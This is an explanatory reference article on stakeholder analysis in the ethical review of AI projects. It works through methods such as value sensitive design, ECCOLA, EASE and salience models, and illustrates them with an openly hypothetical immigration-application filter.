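# Stakeholder Analysis in the Ethical Review of AI Projects

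## What is a stakeholder analysis, and what does an ethical review use it for?

Stakeholder analysis is a procedure for identifying who stands to gain or lose from a project, and what they stand to gain or lose. It began in corporate planning in the 1960s and has since spread to public administration, conflict resolution and project management. An ethical review is any structured examination of a project's effects on people. In the review of an AI project, reviewers use stakeholder analysis to list whom the system will affect, what those people need, and where their claims conflict, and they base the rest of the review on that list.

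In a hypothetical case, an immigration agency receives more applications than its caseworkers can read, so it commissions software that scores each application and sorts it into one of three groups. Applications that look straightforward go to a fast track, and doubtful ones get a full examination. The software recommends refusing the third group, and a caseworker confirms or overturns each recommendation.

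### The wide sense and the narrow sense

A 1963 Stanford Research Institute memorandum defined stakeholders as the groups without whose support an organisation would cease to exist. Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, found that definition too general to guide strategy and too exclusive, so they proposed two others. In the narrow sense, a stakeholder is any identifiable group or individual on which the organisation depends for its continued survival: employees, customer segments, certain suppliers, key government agencies, shareowners and some financial institutions. In the wide sense, a stakeholder is anyone who can affect the organisation's objectives or is affected by their pursuit. This includes protest groups, competitors and trade associations, even though managers may not welcome them.

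*Strategic Management* (Freeman, 1984), the book that made the idea famous, uses "stakeholder" in the wide sense, for any person or group that "can affect or is affected by" what the organisation is trying to achieve.

In the narrow sense, the company that builds the immigration filter has few stakeholders. It depends on the agency that pays it, its engineers, its investors and whoever rents it computing power, but not on applicants, who buy nothing from it. The agency's list is much the same. An agency funded by application fees needs applicants as a group, but it hardly needs any particular person it turns away. Reviewers need the wide sense because the narrow one would leave out the people with the most to lose.

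Freeman had a different reason for including affected people alongside those who can affect a firm. Groups that had no influence on firms twenty years earlier had since gained some, largely because firms had ignored how they were affecting those groups. On this argument, a stakeholder map should include affected people because they may cause the firm trouble later. Freeman expressly set aside whether all stakeholders have an equally legitimate claim on the firm. He also wrote that in practice managers must be "willing to ignore certain groups who will have little or no impact" on the corporation at present.

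An ethical review can use the definition but has to refuse that permission, which could exclude people such as a rejected applicant in another country who has no vote, no lawyer and almost no impact on the agency. Freeman and Reed's grid for sorting stakeholders has the same limitation. It classifies groups by the kind of stake they hold and the kind of power they have (formal, economic or political), and it has no column for people with no power.

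One piece of Freeman's practical advice does carry over intact. Most attempts at stakeholder analysis, he complained, end with a map of generic categories. "Government" is a category, while a particular regulator can take a particular action, so he had managers go on to name specific groups and write out what each had at stake. For the filter, "the public" is useless as an entry. "Applicants whose documents need translating" is an entry that reviewers can do something with. (How a team arrives at such entries is a subject of its own.)

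### Who is who in one system

People on an AI project often say "the user" or "the client" when they mean several different parties. The filter separates them.

| Role | Meaning | In the immigration filter |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Commissions or buys the system and sets its requirements | The immigration agency |
| Deployer | Puts the system to use | The agency again. Had the interior ministry bought the filter for it, the ministry would be the customer and the agency only the deployer |
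| User | Operates the system or works with its output | Caseworkers |
| Decision subject | A person about whom the system makes or informs a decision | Applicants |
| Bystander | Feels the effects without using the system and without a decision of their own at issue | A wife already living in the country, a child, an employer holding a job open |

Designers also make a coarser distinction between direct stakeholders, who use or interact with the system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. (Some studies call the latter "non-interacting stakeholders".) Caseworkers are direct stakeholders of the filter, and the waiting wife is an indirect one. Applicants are indirect stakeholders if they send their papers to the agency and never interact with the software, but they become direct ones if the filter itself sends them a request for a missing bank statement. Their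 stake in the outcome is the same in both cases, so the distinction is a poor guide to who matters, though it predicts fairly well whom developers will meet in their ordinary work.

A stakeholder in any of these roles is an "affected party" if the system affects them, whether or not they have any influence over it. Caseworkers are affected parties too, since the filter changes their jobs.

In software development, a requirement is a statement of what a system must do or what quality it must have. Engineers call the first kind functional ("the filter assigns every application to one of three queues") and the second non-functional ("the filter is equally accurate for applications in every language the agency accepts"). Many ethical concerns become non-functional requirements, though a right to correct a misread document needs a functional one. An iteration, or sprint, is a short cycle of planning,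 building and checking, often a couple of weeks long. Teams that work in iterations expect requirements to change from one cycle to the next, so a list of stakeholders from the first month may no longer fit the system they are building.

### What the list does to the questions

For each stakeholder on the list, reviewers typically ask what the system does to that person, what could go wrong, how bad that would be, and what would prevent it. They use the answers to record harms and choose safeguards. If someone is missing from the list, reviewers don't ask these questions about them, so they record no harm and add no safeguard. The omission is also hard to spot afterwards, because a finished review that found no harm to applicants' children looks very much like one in which nobody considered them.

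Suppose the first stakeholder list for the filter names only the agency and its caseworkers. The reviewers ask whether the filter shortens the backlog, whether a caseworker can see why an application received its score, and whether tired staff will start approving whatever the software recommends. They may also ask about errors, since no agency wants a reputation for bad decisions, but they will consider those errors from the agency's side. A wrongly approved application can turn into a scandal, while a wrongly refused one does the agency little harm unless the applicant appeals, and many will not.

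Once the analysis includes applicants, wrongful refusal counts as a harm to them, and reviewers have more questions to ask. Does an applicant learn that software played a part? Can they correct a date the software misread? Does a clumsy translation lower their score? If the developers trained the filter on past decisions, and past caseworkers were harsher on some nationalities, will the filter repeat the pattern?

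The first list treated delay as a matter of office efficiency. Once the list includes families, delay also means months in which a child lives apart from a parent, perhaps past the birthday on which the child stops qualifying as a dependant. The file also contains personal data about any relative who sponsors the application. If the filter links a household's applications, one doubtful document can delay all of them.

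None of these questions is difficult, and a thoughtful reviewer might raise some of them without a list. The list makes reviewers less likely to miss any, but it doesn't guarantee good answers. A team can still write "applicants" in a spreadsheet and mark them "low risk" without looking further.

### Who conducts a review, and when

Ethical review of AI takes place in at least four settings.

The least formal kind of ethical review is one the team runs itself. Developers, designers and a product manager hold a session at the start of a project, ideally while the design is still easy to change, and may repeat it between iterations. They know the system better than anyone else will, but they also have to meet the deadline and satisfy the customer of the project they are reviewing.

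Some companies have an internal board, usually made up of employees from the legal, policy and engineering departments and occasionally including outsiders. Projects tend to reach the board at points where they need approval, such as the signing of a sensitive contract or a product launch. The company's management decides how much power the board has.

Universities and hospitals have research ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, that examine a study before it begins. Under the Common Rule, the regulation that US federal agencies share for research on human subjects, a committee can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and can later suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) also requires the committee to re-examine research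 that needed full-board review at least once a year, with exceptions such as studies that have only data analysis left.

Lastly, a law may require an impact assessment, a documented review that lists affected parties, possible harms and planned safeguards. Usually, the organisation that will use the system must complete the assessment before use begins. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whoever decides why and how to process personal data must carry out an assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, before an automated decision system goes into production. Some laws also require a new assessment when the system changes.

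The setting of a review largely decides who can be listed as a stakeholder. A research ethics committee starts from the people being studied, while an impact assessment starts from the people a system will affect once it is in use. In the filter example, these are different people.

### The American rule on long-range effects

An American review committee may approve a study only if it finds that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and to the importance of the knowledge that may result. Under the same paragraph, section 46.111(a)(2) of title 45 of the federal code, the committee "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among those risks. The Justice Department's own copy of the rule, in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, contained the same sentence in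 July 2026.

*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) explains this limit through "causal proximity", meaning how directly a harm stems from the research. The recommendations come from SACHRP, the committee that advises the health department on research ethics. Their example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with a juvenile record. The study or its results could stigmatise the families of such teenagers. A review committee should consider that harm because it is direct and careful design could reduce it. The results might also lead a legislature to put those families under surveillance or force them into boot camps. On SACHRP's reading, that harm lies outside the review committee's job because it depends on a chain of other people's choices.

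The rule therefore allows a committee to consider people other than the research subjects. SACHRP wants committees to consider outsiders whom a study exposes to more than minimal risk, and it cites the Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee as the reason. From 1975, the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had not been subjects but had probably caught syphilis from the men in the study.

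AI fits this scheme badly because researchers often build a model so that somebody will apply it. In *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022), Elisa Hurley, executive director of PRIM&R, an organisation for research-ethics professionals, argued that the most serious risk in AI research falls on the people the tool is later used on. Her example is an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to pick out patients for extra care. Its designers took past spending on a patient as a measure of medical need. Less had been spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The people whose records trained such a system face a fairly small risk, mainly of being re-identified.

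The advisory committee, SACHRP, reached a similar view of its own rule. According to its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), most review boards would read the sentence on long-range effects as ruling out protection against group harms from profiling or from the reinforcement of existing bias. It also noted that a board may count a study's expected benefits to society but not the corresponding harms. Margaret Levi of Stanford goes further in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, saying that the law prohibits boards from considering downstream consequences. That is somewhat too strong, because the text says "should not" and concerns only the application of knowledge, and SACHRP found nothing in the regulations that bars a board from looking at risks to outsiders. The distinction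 may make little practical difference, though, if most boards read the rule as Levi does.

A revision of the Common Rule is under way, but it apparently won't change this sentence. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says the department is considering changes to the rule. Its examples are clearer terminology, wider exemptions for low-risk research and easier handling of trivial changes to a study. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, an association of American public universities, puts the revision at the proposed-rule stage.

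Suppose university researchers develop the immigration filter from ten years of decided applications. If the files no longer identify anyone, the study may be exempt from full review. If a committee does review it, the members will ask about the people in those files and whether their data could leak. The filter may also wrongly mark next year's applicants for refusal, but that counts as a long-range effect, which the committee does not weigh. If the researchers try the filter on live applications during the study, a wrongful refusal would be a direct result of the research, and the committee could weigh it. Otherwise, another review, such as the developers' own or the agency's impact assessment, has to consider what the filter does to applicants.

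## How do you find everyone an AI system will affect?

Whichever review covers the filter's effects on applicants first needs a list of the people affected. Several methods help a team draw one up, all by having the team answer questions about its system on a worksheet, board or card. Some methods start with the people who use the system, others with rights and vulnerability, and others with the data, so the choice of method partly determines whom the team finds.

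### Starting from the user

Researchers in human–computer interaction began developing value sensitive design in the 1990s so that designers would consider human values while they could still change the design. The steps in *Stakeholder Analysis*, a short online guide for designers, come from the approach's main textbook, Batya Friedman and David Hendry's *Value Sensitive Design* (2019). A team following these steps names the individuals, groups, organisations, institutions and societies that its technology might reasonably affect. It sorts them into direct and indirect stakeholders, then lists possible benefits, harms and tensions. The result is an annotated map of stakeholders.

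Tension can arise between two groups, when one gains at the other's expense, or within a single person. For example, an applicant wants a quick answer but also wants somebody to read the whole file.

Sorting people into two columns, direct and indirect, is probably the most useful step, because a team will find it hard to ignore an empty column. The developers of the immigration filter would quickly list caseworkers as direct, because they have met some, but they would have to think harder to fill the indirect column. *Value-Driven Analysis and Design (VDAD)*, a guide for software teams, makes the same division, calling the groups "visible" and "invisible". Teams usually identify visible stakeholders while working out what functions the system needs, but they have to anticipate the invisible ones.

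Value sensitive design is weak on how to anticipate the people a system will affect. *ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2021) cites a complaint from other researchers that the approach offers too little practical guidance. Teams that want more prompting can use the *Envisioning Cards*, a 42-card toolkit for the approach.

IEEE 7000-2021, an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns during system design, turns similar ideas into a formal process. The project team first describes how the system would operate and in what setting, including who its direct and indirect stakeholders are. The team then works with representatives of those stakeholders to identify the values at stake by considering the system's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties it might breach. The team records the results in a value register, which it later uses to write requirements.

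### Starting from rights and vulnerability

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has a longer procedure for public bodies. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Sustainability in Practice*, define stakeholders much as Freeman did, with one addition. Their definition also covers people whose characteristics put them in a position of advantage or vulnerability towards an organisation's decisions. The team fills in a Project Summary Report, and the stakeholder analysis takes up the first part of it:

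1. **Describe the system, its use, its domain and its data.** How many people would it affect if it grew as large as it could, for how long, and over what area? Do outside suppliers build any part of it? Does the data come from a vendor, or from datasets that somebody collected for another purpose? What might users try to do with the system beyond its intended use?
2. **Name the stakeholders.** Which of them have characteristics that the law protects against discrimination, such as age, disability, race or religion? Do other circumstances make some of them vulnerable?
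3. **Sketch the effects.** How could the system affect people's dignity, their connections with each other, their wellbeing, and justice? What harm could it do if it fails or if someone misuses it?
4. **Assess salience,** meaning how much priority each group's claim deserves (a dispute in its own right).

The team members then consider their own backgrounds, which the workbook calls "positionality", and ask whose viewpoints are missing from the team. They also decide how much to involve stakeholders, from informing them to letting them make decisions. They revise the report after each later impact assessment.

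The questions about data are easy to skim past, but they help identify people most teams would overlook. The filter's developers would have to answer that their data is second-hand. Former applicants gave the agency their marriage certificates and bank statements to get a visa, without knowing that software would learn from these documents. Those applicants belong on the list, even though the agency closed their cases years ago.

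A weakness of the procedure is that the first round takes place inside the organisation, where the team works from desk research and documents such as the business case. If the agency wrote the business case for the filter, the first list of stakeholders is likely to reflect the agency's idea of who matters.

A shorter version came out of the institute's work with staff at the UK Ministry of Justice. The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet* (2025) is the script for a workshop. Participants describe the system and consider its possible effects before they name any groups. Then they work through these questions:

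- Which groups already take an interest in the system or its domain?
- Which groups is it most likely to affect?
- Which groups most need its benefits?
- Which groups have the most power, and which the least?
- Which groups have influence in communities or politics, and which have little?
- Whose rights might it affect, and which groups have both protected and vulnerable characteristics?

In the longer workbook, the team names people first and effects second. The booklet starts with effects, which can help a team find people it would otherwise miss. A team that starts from the effect "a decision arrives late" soon thinks of a child about to pass the age limit for dependants, whom it might never identify by listing types of applicant. But the booklet has no questions about suppliers or where the data came from, and participants only have to describe the training data. This omission matters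 in a justice ministry, where systems may well learn from old case files.

### Starting from the data

Kaila, Jääskeläinen and Holzapfel (2023), in *Ethically Aligned Stakeholder Elicitation (EASE)*, devised a 90-minute workshop for researchers who build AI for music. They adapted their prompts from the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet by the Open Data Institute, and turned them into questions that begin with "who" or "whose". A team can answer "Where did you get the data?" with the name of a dataset, but it can only answer "Who provides the data?" with people or organisations. In shortened form, the nine questions are:

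1. Who provides the data?
2. Who is the data about?
3. Whose permission do you need to use it?
4. Whose personal or sensitive data does it include?
5. Who will use the project or its end product?
6. Who sets the rules for your use of data?
7. With whom will you share information about the project?
8. Who could come to harm inadvertently, through the project, its data use or its result?
9. Who could benefit without using it?

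Kaila and colleagues made a printed board for the workshop, with the questions arranged around a circle. Participants write one stakeholder or group on each note, as specifically as they can, and place the note on the circle. Then they merge duplicates and move the notes to a grid with power on one axis and interest on the other. Power is the ability to influence the project's direction and decisions, and interest is how keen a group is to press its expectations on those decisions.

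The participants then discuss the two corners of the grid where interest is high. For groups with high power, they ask whether the project's expectations match the groups' own and whether the groups' influence could serve a good purpose. For groups with low power, they ask how those people will learn of the risks, how they can complain or appeal, and what would reduce the harm to them. The team finishes the workshop with a completed grid and a list of action points.

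Unlike Freeman and Reed's grid, this one has a place for people with no power. But its definition of interest gives a low rating to people who have never heard of a project, because they can't press their expectations on it. A former applicant whose file trained the filter is therefore placed in the corner for low power and low interest, and the workshop has no questions for that corner. A team could fix this by placing people according to how much they would care if they knew about the project. Participants also pointed out that none of the nine prompt questions covered funders, who can shape a research project's topic, methods and handling of data.

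### The ECCOLA deck

ECCOLA is a deck of 21 cards for software teams, made by researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. It has eight themes. The opening theme, "Analyze", has only one card, number 0, and Agbese, Alanen and colleagues (2021), in *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems*, give its subject as the analysis of stakeholders. Six cards deal with transparency. The other 14 cover safety and security, fairness, data, agency and oversight, wellbeing, and accountability. (Published lists number some of these cards differently, so it is safer to look a card up by its title.)

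Every card has the same layout, with a motivation, a set of questions under "What to Do", a practical example and blank space for notes. The cards contain no answers. *ECCOLA* (2020), the researchers' first paper on the deck, reproduces the card on communication, which has questions about what the team tells users, whether people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and whether the general public also needs information. It makes sense for stakeholders to come first, because a team has to know who it is addressing before it can decide what to communicate.

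In 2018, before developing the deck, the researchers tested RESOLVEDD, a procedure from business ethics, on student developers. The students found it a poor fit for their work, but the researchers kept some of its ideas, including a thorough stakeholder analysis as the basis for the ethical analysis. They then tested three early versions of ECCOLA on 27 student teams. On average, 53% of the teams used the cards about ethical principles, compared with 75% for the other cards. Cards on practical matters and on the big picture of a project did best.

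In mid-2019, two developers used an adapted version of the deck on a real blockchain project, which served as a commercial-style test case. After watching and interviewing them, the researchers concluded that stakeholder analysis needed more attention and added cards to support it. Vakkuri and colleagues describe the new cards as covering stakeholders and requirements, to help a team understand "the big picture at hand". Two developers are limited evidence for redesigning a method, although the students' preference for big-picture cards also supports the change. Later that year, the researchers had one group at a conference workshop use the improved deck to design an AI system that filters and evaluates immigration applications, the source of the example in this reference.

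A team picks the cards that seem relevant to each iteration, so it could skip card 0. According to the deck's instructions, the *Game sheet*, the team should record its selection and reasons on a Work Product Sheet, along with any actions it takes because of a card. A reviewer who reads the sheets can then see whether the team ever did a stakeholder analysis.

### Along the supply chain

None of these methods covers everyone from the people behind the data to the people affected by the result. To do that, a team can follow the system from data collection to use and ask at each stage who does the work, whom the data describes, and who would suffer from a mistake.

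Suppose the developers train the filter on ten years of decided applications. The former applicants contributed the data, but the files also describe sponsors, relatives, employers and people who wrote reference letters. They also include the decisions of former caseworkers. The software learns to imitate those decisions, and an audit of the software could show which caseworkers refused certain nationalities more often.

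Before the software can learn to read a scanned birth certificate, somebody may have to mark which words are the name and which numbers are the date. The people who do this, called annotators, are often contractors, sometimes in another country. On this project they would spend their days reading strangers' bank statements and letters about family breakdown. EASE has no question about who labelled the data. A team that uses the Turing Institute's template has to name its suppliers and subcontractors, but it can do that by writing down a company's name, so it should also ask who does the work there.

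Looking at suppliers can also help the team find people the system will affect. If the filter relies on a bought-in translation tool that handles Tigrinya badly, Tigrinya speakers are a separate group with their own problem, and the team would miss them if it treated all applicants as one group.

The agency that deploys the filter comes next, along with its staff, including those who handle complaints and appeals. The applicants, who are the decision subjects, come after them, followed by bystanders such as families, employers and legal advisers. The chain may go further, since the police or a benefits office might ask for the scores once the agency has one for every applicant. The template's question about uses beyond the intended one is a good place to identify such uses.

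### Where to stop

*Value-Driven Analysis and Design* aims to identify all human beings whom the system somehow affects. Taken literally, that would make the filter's list endless. Taxpayers pay for the filter, residents live alongside the people it lets in, and its data centre draws power from a grid that other people use. A list of everyone doesn't help reviewers decide where to look. But a team that stops early will probably have listed only the people it already knew.

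Value sensitive design limits the search with the word "reasonably", which leaves the team to decide where to stop. Teams find this decision hard. When six groups of music researchers tried EASE, they named between 9 and 30 stakeholders each, and two groups wondered how far to follow the chain of data extraction and preparation. Kaila and colleagues gave no cut-off point, but advised continuing to reflect after the workshop.

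One possible rule is that a stakeholder must have something at risk. This works well in easy cases: it excludes a tourist who reads about the filter in a newspaper and includes the wife waiting for her husband's visa. It also includes former applicants, because their privacy is at risk even though they are no longer waiting for a decision.

The rule misses people who can affect the project but have nothing to lose. A data protection regulator would not be harmed if the filter made bad decisions, but it might be able to stop the project, and anyone who can affect a system is a stakeholder. The rule therefore identifies only affected parties, and the team needs a second, shorter list of those who can affect the project. People who only stand to gain are less of a problem, because they risk not getting the benefit they hope for. For example, an employer may hope to get a new engineer sooner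 and be disappointed.

A bigger objection is that the rule excludes almost nobody, since every taxpayer has a few pence at stake. The team therefore has to judge how much each group could lose and how likely the loss is. This is circular, because the team was drawing up the list to find that out.

The Turing Institute's procedure has a version of the same problem. Leslie and colleagues allow low-stakes projects to engage less with stakeholders, although they want every team to consider engagement seriously. But the team judges the stakes itself in a preliminary assessment, possibly before it has found the people with most to lose. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), an earlier proposal for the Council of Europe, relies less on the team's impression. The team still answers questions about risk factors itself, but a digital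 form turns its answers into a provisional risk level and a list of things to follow up.

The best way to find everyone affected is to write the list first and cut it afterwards. The team starts by listing groups without arguing about who belongs. It then keeps a group if it can say what the group could lose, how the system would cause the loss, and how this differs from what happens to a group already on the list. If there is no difference, it merges the two groups. It keeps a group that faces severe harm even if the harm is unlikely. The team can stop looking when the last few additions have raised no new questions about the design. It should also record which groups it removed and why, because a later reviewer may disagree.

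This test removes taxpayers from the filter's list because their loss is small and the agency's interest in keeping costs down already covers it. It also removes "residents," unless someone can name a specific group of residents and an effect on them.

### The filter's first stakeholder table

The table below applies the steps of value sensitive design to the imaginary immigration filter, and also uses the supply chain to identify stakeholders. Its entries are invented examples of the guesses a team might make in a first session. Applicants are listed as indirect stakeholders on the assumption that the filter never contacts them itself. The table covers only affected parties, so the regulator would go on the second list.

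| People | Direct or indirect | Could gain | Could lose | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Direct | Less routine sorting | Skill and discretion; they may also take the blame for refusals that the software recommended | How many minutes will they have to check a recommended refusal? |
| Agency managers | Direct, if they use its reports | A shorter backlog | Public trust, after a visible mistake | Who has the authority to switch the filter off? |
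| Applicants with simple cases | Indirect | A decision within days | Their place in the fast track, if the software misreads a document | Can they see and correct what the software read? |
| Applicants whose documents need translating | Indirect | A quicker decision, if the translation is good | A fair hearing, if a clumsy translation lowers their score | How accurate is the filter in each language? |
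| Applicants of nationalities that past caseworkers often refused | Indirect | More even treatment, if the developers correct the pattern | A fair chance, if the filter repeats it | Do similar files get different scores for different nationalities? |
| Applicants with unusual histories or missing papers | Indirect | A full examination by a person | Months in the slow queue | Will the agency keep enough staff for that queue? |
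| Partners and children waiting for an applicant | Indirect | An earlier reunion | Time together; a child may pass the age limit | Can the filter flag cases with a deadline? |
| Sponsors and relatives named in a file | Indirect | An earlier reunion, for some | Privacy; one doubtful document may delay the whole household | Does the filter link applications, and do these people know? |
| Employers holding a job open | Indirect | An earlier start date | The person they wanted to hire | Do small firms' applicants score lower because few appear in the old files? |
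| Former applicants whose files trained the filter | Indirect | Nothing obvious | Control over papers that they supplied for another purpose | May the agency lawfully reuse the files? |
| Former caseworkers whose decisions trained it | Indirect | Nothing obvious | Their reputation, if an audit singles them out | Do the training records show who made each decision? |
| Annotators | Indirect | Paid work | Peace of mind, after long days with distressing papers | Who employs them, and on what terms? |
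| Immigration lawyers and advisers | Indirect | Clearer grounds for an appeal, if the agency discloses the score | The ability to advise on a decision they can't examine | Will refusal letters mention the recommendation? |
| Judges and staff who hear appeals | Indirect | Better records of how the agency decided | Time, if refusals rise | Will they see the score? |
| People who never apply because they fear the software | Indirect | Nothing | The chance to immigrate | How would anyone notice them? |

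Some tensions appear only when the team compares the rows. The fast track helps people with simple cases, and it could help everyone else if caseworkers spend the time they save on the difficult files. If the agency cuts staff instead, applicants with missing papers will wait longer. Another tension is that the developers need to know former applicants' nationalities to check whether the filter is harsh on certain nationalities, but those applicants may prefer the agency to delete such details.

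The open questions also need different people to answer them. The agency can settle the one about refusal letters in an afternoon. The developers can measure accuracy by language if they have enough files in each. But the agency's records won't show who never applied, so the team would have to ask outside the agency, perhaps starting with the advisers in the thirteenth row.

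## Whose claims should weigh most when they conflict?

Some stakeholders in the filter's table want conflicting things. Agency managers want a shorter backlog, and the quickest way to get one is to give caseworkers less time to check each recommended refusal. An applicant facing refusal wants the caseworker to take longer. The team can't fully satisfy both, so it has to decide whose claim comes first.

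### Power, legitimacy and urgency

The best-known way of ranking claims comes from management research. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) wanted to explain why managers respond to some stakeholders and ignore others. They defined salience as "the degree to which managers give priority to competing stakeholder claims" and argued that it depends on three attributes.

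Power is the ability to get one's way through force, money or prestige. Legitimacy is the perception that a claim is proper by society's standards. A claim is urgent if it can't wait and matters a great deal to the person making it.

According to the model, managers give low priority to stakeholders with one attribute, moderate priority to those with two, and high priority to those with all three. Someone with none doesn't count as a stakeholder. The attributes combine into seven classes, shown here with invented examples from the immigration filter.

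| Class | Attributes | Priority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | Low | A newspaper that could start a scandal but hasn't heard of the filter |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | Low | Former applicants who don't know that their files trained the software |
| Demanding | Urgency | Low | A rival vendor that emails every week, desperate for a contract |
| Dominant | Power and legitimacy | Moderate | The finance ministry, which pays part of the bill and is in no hurry |
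| Dangerous | Power and urgency | Moderate | A hacker who has stolen applicants' files and threatens to publish them on Friday |
| Dependent | Legitimacy and urgency | Moderate | A father whose child will soon be too old to qualify as a dependant |
| Definitive | All three | High | The minister in charge of the agency, who has promised a shorter backlog by spring |

A stakeholder's class can change, and it depends on how the manager perceives them. If agency staff assume that most people they refuse were cheating, they will see the father's claim as urgent but not legitimate, which puts him in the same class as the rival vendor. If a court takes up his case, he gains power and moves into the top class.

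Mitchell and colleagues illustrated dependent stakeholders with the residents and wildlife near the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. These stakeholders had urgent and legitimate claims but needed the Alaskan government and the courts to press them.

### The power-interest grid

Project managers often use a simpler tool, the same kind of grid that Kaila and colleagues used in their workshop. In project management, each of its four boxes comes with standard advice:

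- **High power, high interest:** manage closely.
- **High power, low interest:** keep satisfied.
- **Low power, high interest:** keep informed.
- **Low power, low interest:** monitor, with little effort.

Tools of this kind also appear in general guidance on AI. ForHumanity's draft guide *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI System Project* (2025) has an appendix on stakeholder matrices.

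The grid is useful for deciding how managers should spend their time. A neglected finance ministry can end a project, so the agency has good reason to keep it satisfied. But the grid would also have the agency "manage" the minister closely and only keep the father "informed", which is too little for a man whose family the software may keep apart. The agency would monitor former applicants only occasionally, because the grid classes them as having low power and low interest.

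### When a description becomes advice

The main objection to both tools is that they describe whom managers attend to. If reviewers use them to decide whom managers *should* attend to, people without power rank last or near last. On the grid, they stay in the bottom two boxes however much they stand to lose. In the salience model, the father can't reach the top class without power, and he ties with the hacker.

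Neither tool accounts for the size of the harm a project could do to someone. Urgency comes closest, because it includes how much a claim matters to the person making it. But somebody has to make the claim, and a person who doesn't know that software sorted their application is unlikely to complain about it.

In the model's defence, Mitchell and colleagues built the salience model to describe which stakeholders managers actually notice. They distinguished this from the normative question of whom managers should treat as stakeholders. They also had an ethical reason for studying power, since a manager who doesn't know who could wreck a project is badly placed to protect anyone in it. Miller (2022), in *Stakeholder-accountability model for artificial intelligence projects*, reads them as suggesting that managers should serve the legal and moral interests of legitimate stakeholders.

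This defence holds for the original paper, but not for a team that has copied the three attributes into a spreadsheet under the heading "priority". The team would do better to use the model to predict who will be neglected. It could sort the filter's stakeholders into the seven classes and treat the dependent class as a list of people who need someone present to argue for them. It should also look closely at anyone who seems to have none of the three attributes.

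Dropping an attribute can make the problem worse. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, uses power and urgency but leaves out legitimacy, because these chains are new and neither law nor custom has settled whose claims are legitimate. That caution is reasonable for supply chains, but if the filter's stakeholders were ranked the same way, the father would have only urgency and the hacker would outrank him.

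### Adding harm, need and vulnerability

Gloria Miller, who studies the management of AI projects, proposed a repair in another paper from 2022. As Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, explain, Miller added harm as a fourth attribute, meaning how badly a project could affect a stakeholder's interests. It covers:

- harms such as injury, death, psychological distress, surveillance and limits on freedom of movement;
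- losses, for example of privacy, money or a job;
- damage to trust, reputation or the environment.

Miller's accountability paper argues that AI projects need this because a system built into a popular platform can affect people all over the world, many of whom have no dealings with the project. Yet Miller notes that most research on project stakeholders treats them as beneficiaries and pays little attention to what the project does to them. Miller also adopts Derry's suggestion that the stakeholder model should centre on the community and the environment, with business as "just one of many stakeholders".

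Jauhar and colleagues apply the four attributes to software that helps Indian courts predict whether prisoners awaiting trial will commit further crimes. The prisoners have little power, but they count as stakeholders because they could be harmed directly and their claims are urgent. Judges count because they have legitimate authority over the decision, and politicians because they can influence it.

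This gets the prisoners onto the list, but it doesn't settle what happens when they and the politicians disagree. Jauhar and colleagues accept that such classifications are subjective and think the label hardly matters as long as the person is included, but it does matter in a conflict. If a team counts attributes, the father has three (legitimacy, urgency and harm), the same number as the minister. But the minister might lose office if the filter fails, which is also a harm and would bring the minister's total to four. Because each attribute is marked only as present or absent, the count ignores severity and treats a lost job and a lost childhood as equal harms.

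They do suggest hearing from stakeholders during a project in order of urgency, then expertise, then power. But they add that this order is "very unlikely to play out", because powerful stakeholders will have more control over the process.

The Alan Turing Institute kept the word "salience" but changed what a team looks for. Its questions ask teams to identify who most needs the system's benefits, who is vulnerable and whose influence is limited. Leslie and colleagues have the team compare stakeholders' interests, rights, vulnerabilities and advantages, so a stakeholder's lack of power becomes a reason to give them more attention.

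*Ethical risk for AI* (2025) gives a philosophical argument for this reversal, drawing partly on republican political theory. A person is at ethical risk if they depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system and that decision-maker could wrong or harm them by neglecting a responsibility. The father is in this position from the day he applies, even if the filter eventually reads his documents correctly.

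The team still can't rank claims by powerlessness alone. An applicant annoyed by an ugly letter may have as little power as the father but much less to lose. Asking the Turing Institute's questions would reveal the difference, but the team has to decide how much weight to give each answer.

### Rating each right separately

A team can avoid ranking people by asking which of their rights the system threatens, and how seriously. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for this. The European Commission's research ethics team published the note in May 2026 for scientists applying for EU research funding and the experts who review their proposals. It is expert advice, not official EU guidance.

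The team lists the rights that the system could affect and rates the risk to each as low, medium, high or very high. Rijo's (2026) trade-press account, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes four factors behind the rating. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, and severity depends on how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to put right. The team doesn't turn the levels into numbers or average them across rights.

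The father and his child have a right to family life, former applicants have a right to the protection of their data, and caseworkers have a right to fair working conditions. The minister's influence should not affect these ratings, because disappointing a minister does not violate anyone's rights. A shorter backlog still counts in the filter's favour, because waiting harms applicants.

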